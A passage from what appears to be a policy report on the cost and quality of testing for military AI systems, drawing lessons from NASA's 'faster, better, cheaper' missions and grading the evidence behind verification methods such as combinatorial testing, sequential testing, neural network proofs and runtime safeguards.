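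A 2026 study of 90 science missions is less favourable to cheap spacecraft. Universe Today's *Why NASA’s Cheapest Missions Produce the Least Science* reports that Koeppel and Dreier of the Planetary Society found no planetary mission costing under $100 million that had led to a paper with more than 100 citations. Nine missions in that price range, across all fields, produced no science, while none costing more than $450 million failed. This does not refute the earlier defence, since NEAR and Pathfinder each cost more than $100 million, but it suggests that savings can go too far and that counting all publications may hide a loss of important ones.

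Mosher pointed out in a 1999 conference paper that managers can impose "faster" and "cheaper" by setting a deadline and a budget, which leaves "better" as the result to measure. Figures from the Aerospace Corporation (2008) show why meeting a deadline is weak evidence of success. Planetary missions have short launch windows, and their schedules slipped by only 3.9 percent on average, compared with 38.3 percent for missions orbiting Earth. But only 30 percent of the ten planetary missions fully succeeded, compared with 84 percent of the 56 others. Planetary missions are also harder, so the deadlines may explain only part of the difference.

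Who does the measuring also matters. *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment* (Smart, Fryer and Born, 2001) reports that an earlier Aerospace Corporation study was highly critical of NASA's approach, but that the study's conclusions did not match the experience of NASA's own Goddard Space Flight Center, where two of the paper's three authors worked.

Success per dollar is a reasonable measure for a cheap reconnaissance drone if losing a few aircraft harms nobody, but a poor one for a detector that cues a weapon, because extra successes do not make up for an attack on a civilian truck. Ward accepts that people tolerate failure less on crewed missions. NASA also knew when a spacecraft had stopped transmitting, whereas a unit may never learn that its detector missed a column. A programme that counts only the failures it notices will therefore overestimate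 its successes per dollar.

### Grading the methods

For each method, the table grades the public evidence for savings and for quality separately. "Calculation" means that the saving follows mathematically if the assumptions hold, so a trial needs to check those assumptions.

| Method | Evidence that it saves time or work | Evidence that it checks better |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance cases with reusable evidence | Stated target | Stated target |
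| Combinatorial testing | Calculation | Stated target for learned components |
| Sequential testing | Calculation | None needed, because it keeps the same risks of error |
| Weighted sampling of test pictures | Independent comparison, with mixed results | Independent comparison, with mixed results |
| Ranking pictures before marking them | Independent comparison | Independent comparison, but confident mistakes escape |
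| Adaptive stress testing | No measured saving | Developer's demonstration |
| Simulation in place of live trials | Developer's own estimate for Aegis | No public comparison |
| Linked live and simulated trials, as in Project Zeus | Stated target | Stated target |
| Cheaper prototypes and access to the design, as in the Freeman study | Stated target | Stated target |
| Proofs about neural networks | Independent comparison of tools, but not with testing | Calculation, for narrow properties |
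| Proofs about ordinary code, written with language models | Developer's demonstration | Developer's demonstration |
| Runtime safeguards | Calculation | Record in service for preventing crashes into the ground |
| Automated test pipelines | Stated target, from a model of the work | Stated target |
| DARPA's certification tools | Developer's demonstration, without figures | Developer's demonstration |

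Most of the independent comparisons use public networks and data, which anyone can download and test again. Weapons programmes seldom publish enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. DOT&E could make such comparisons with classified results, but it has had fewer staff since the 2025 cuts.
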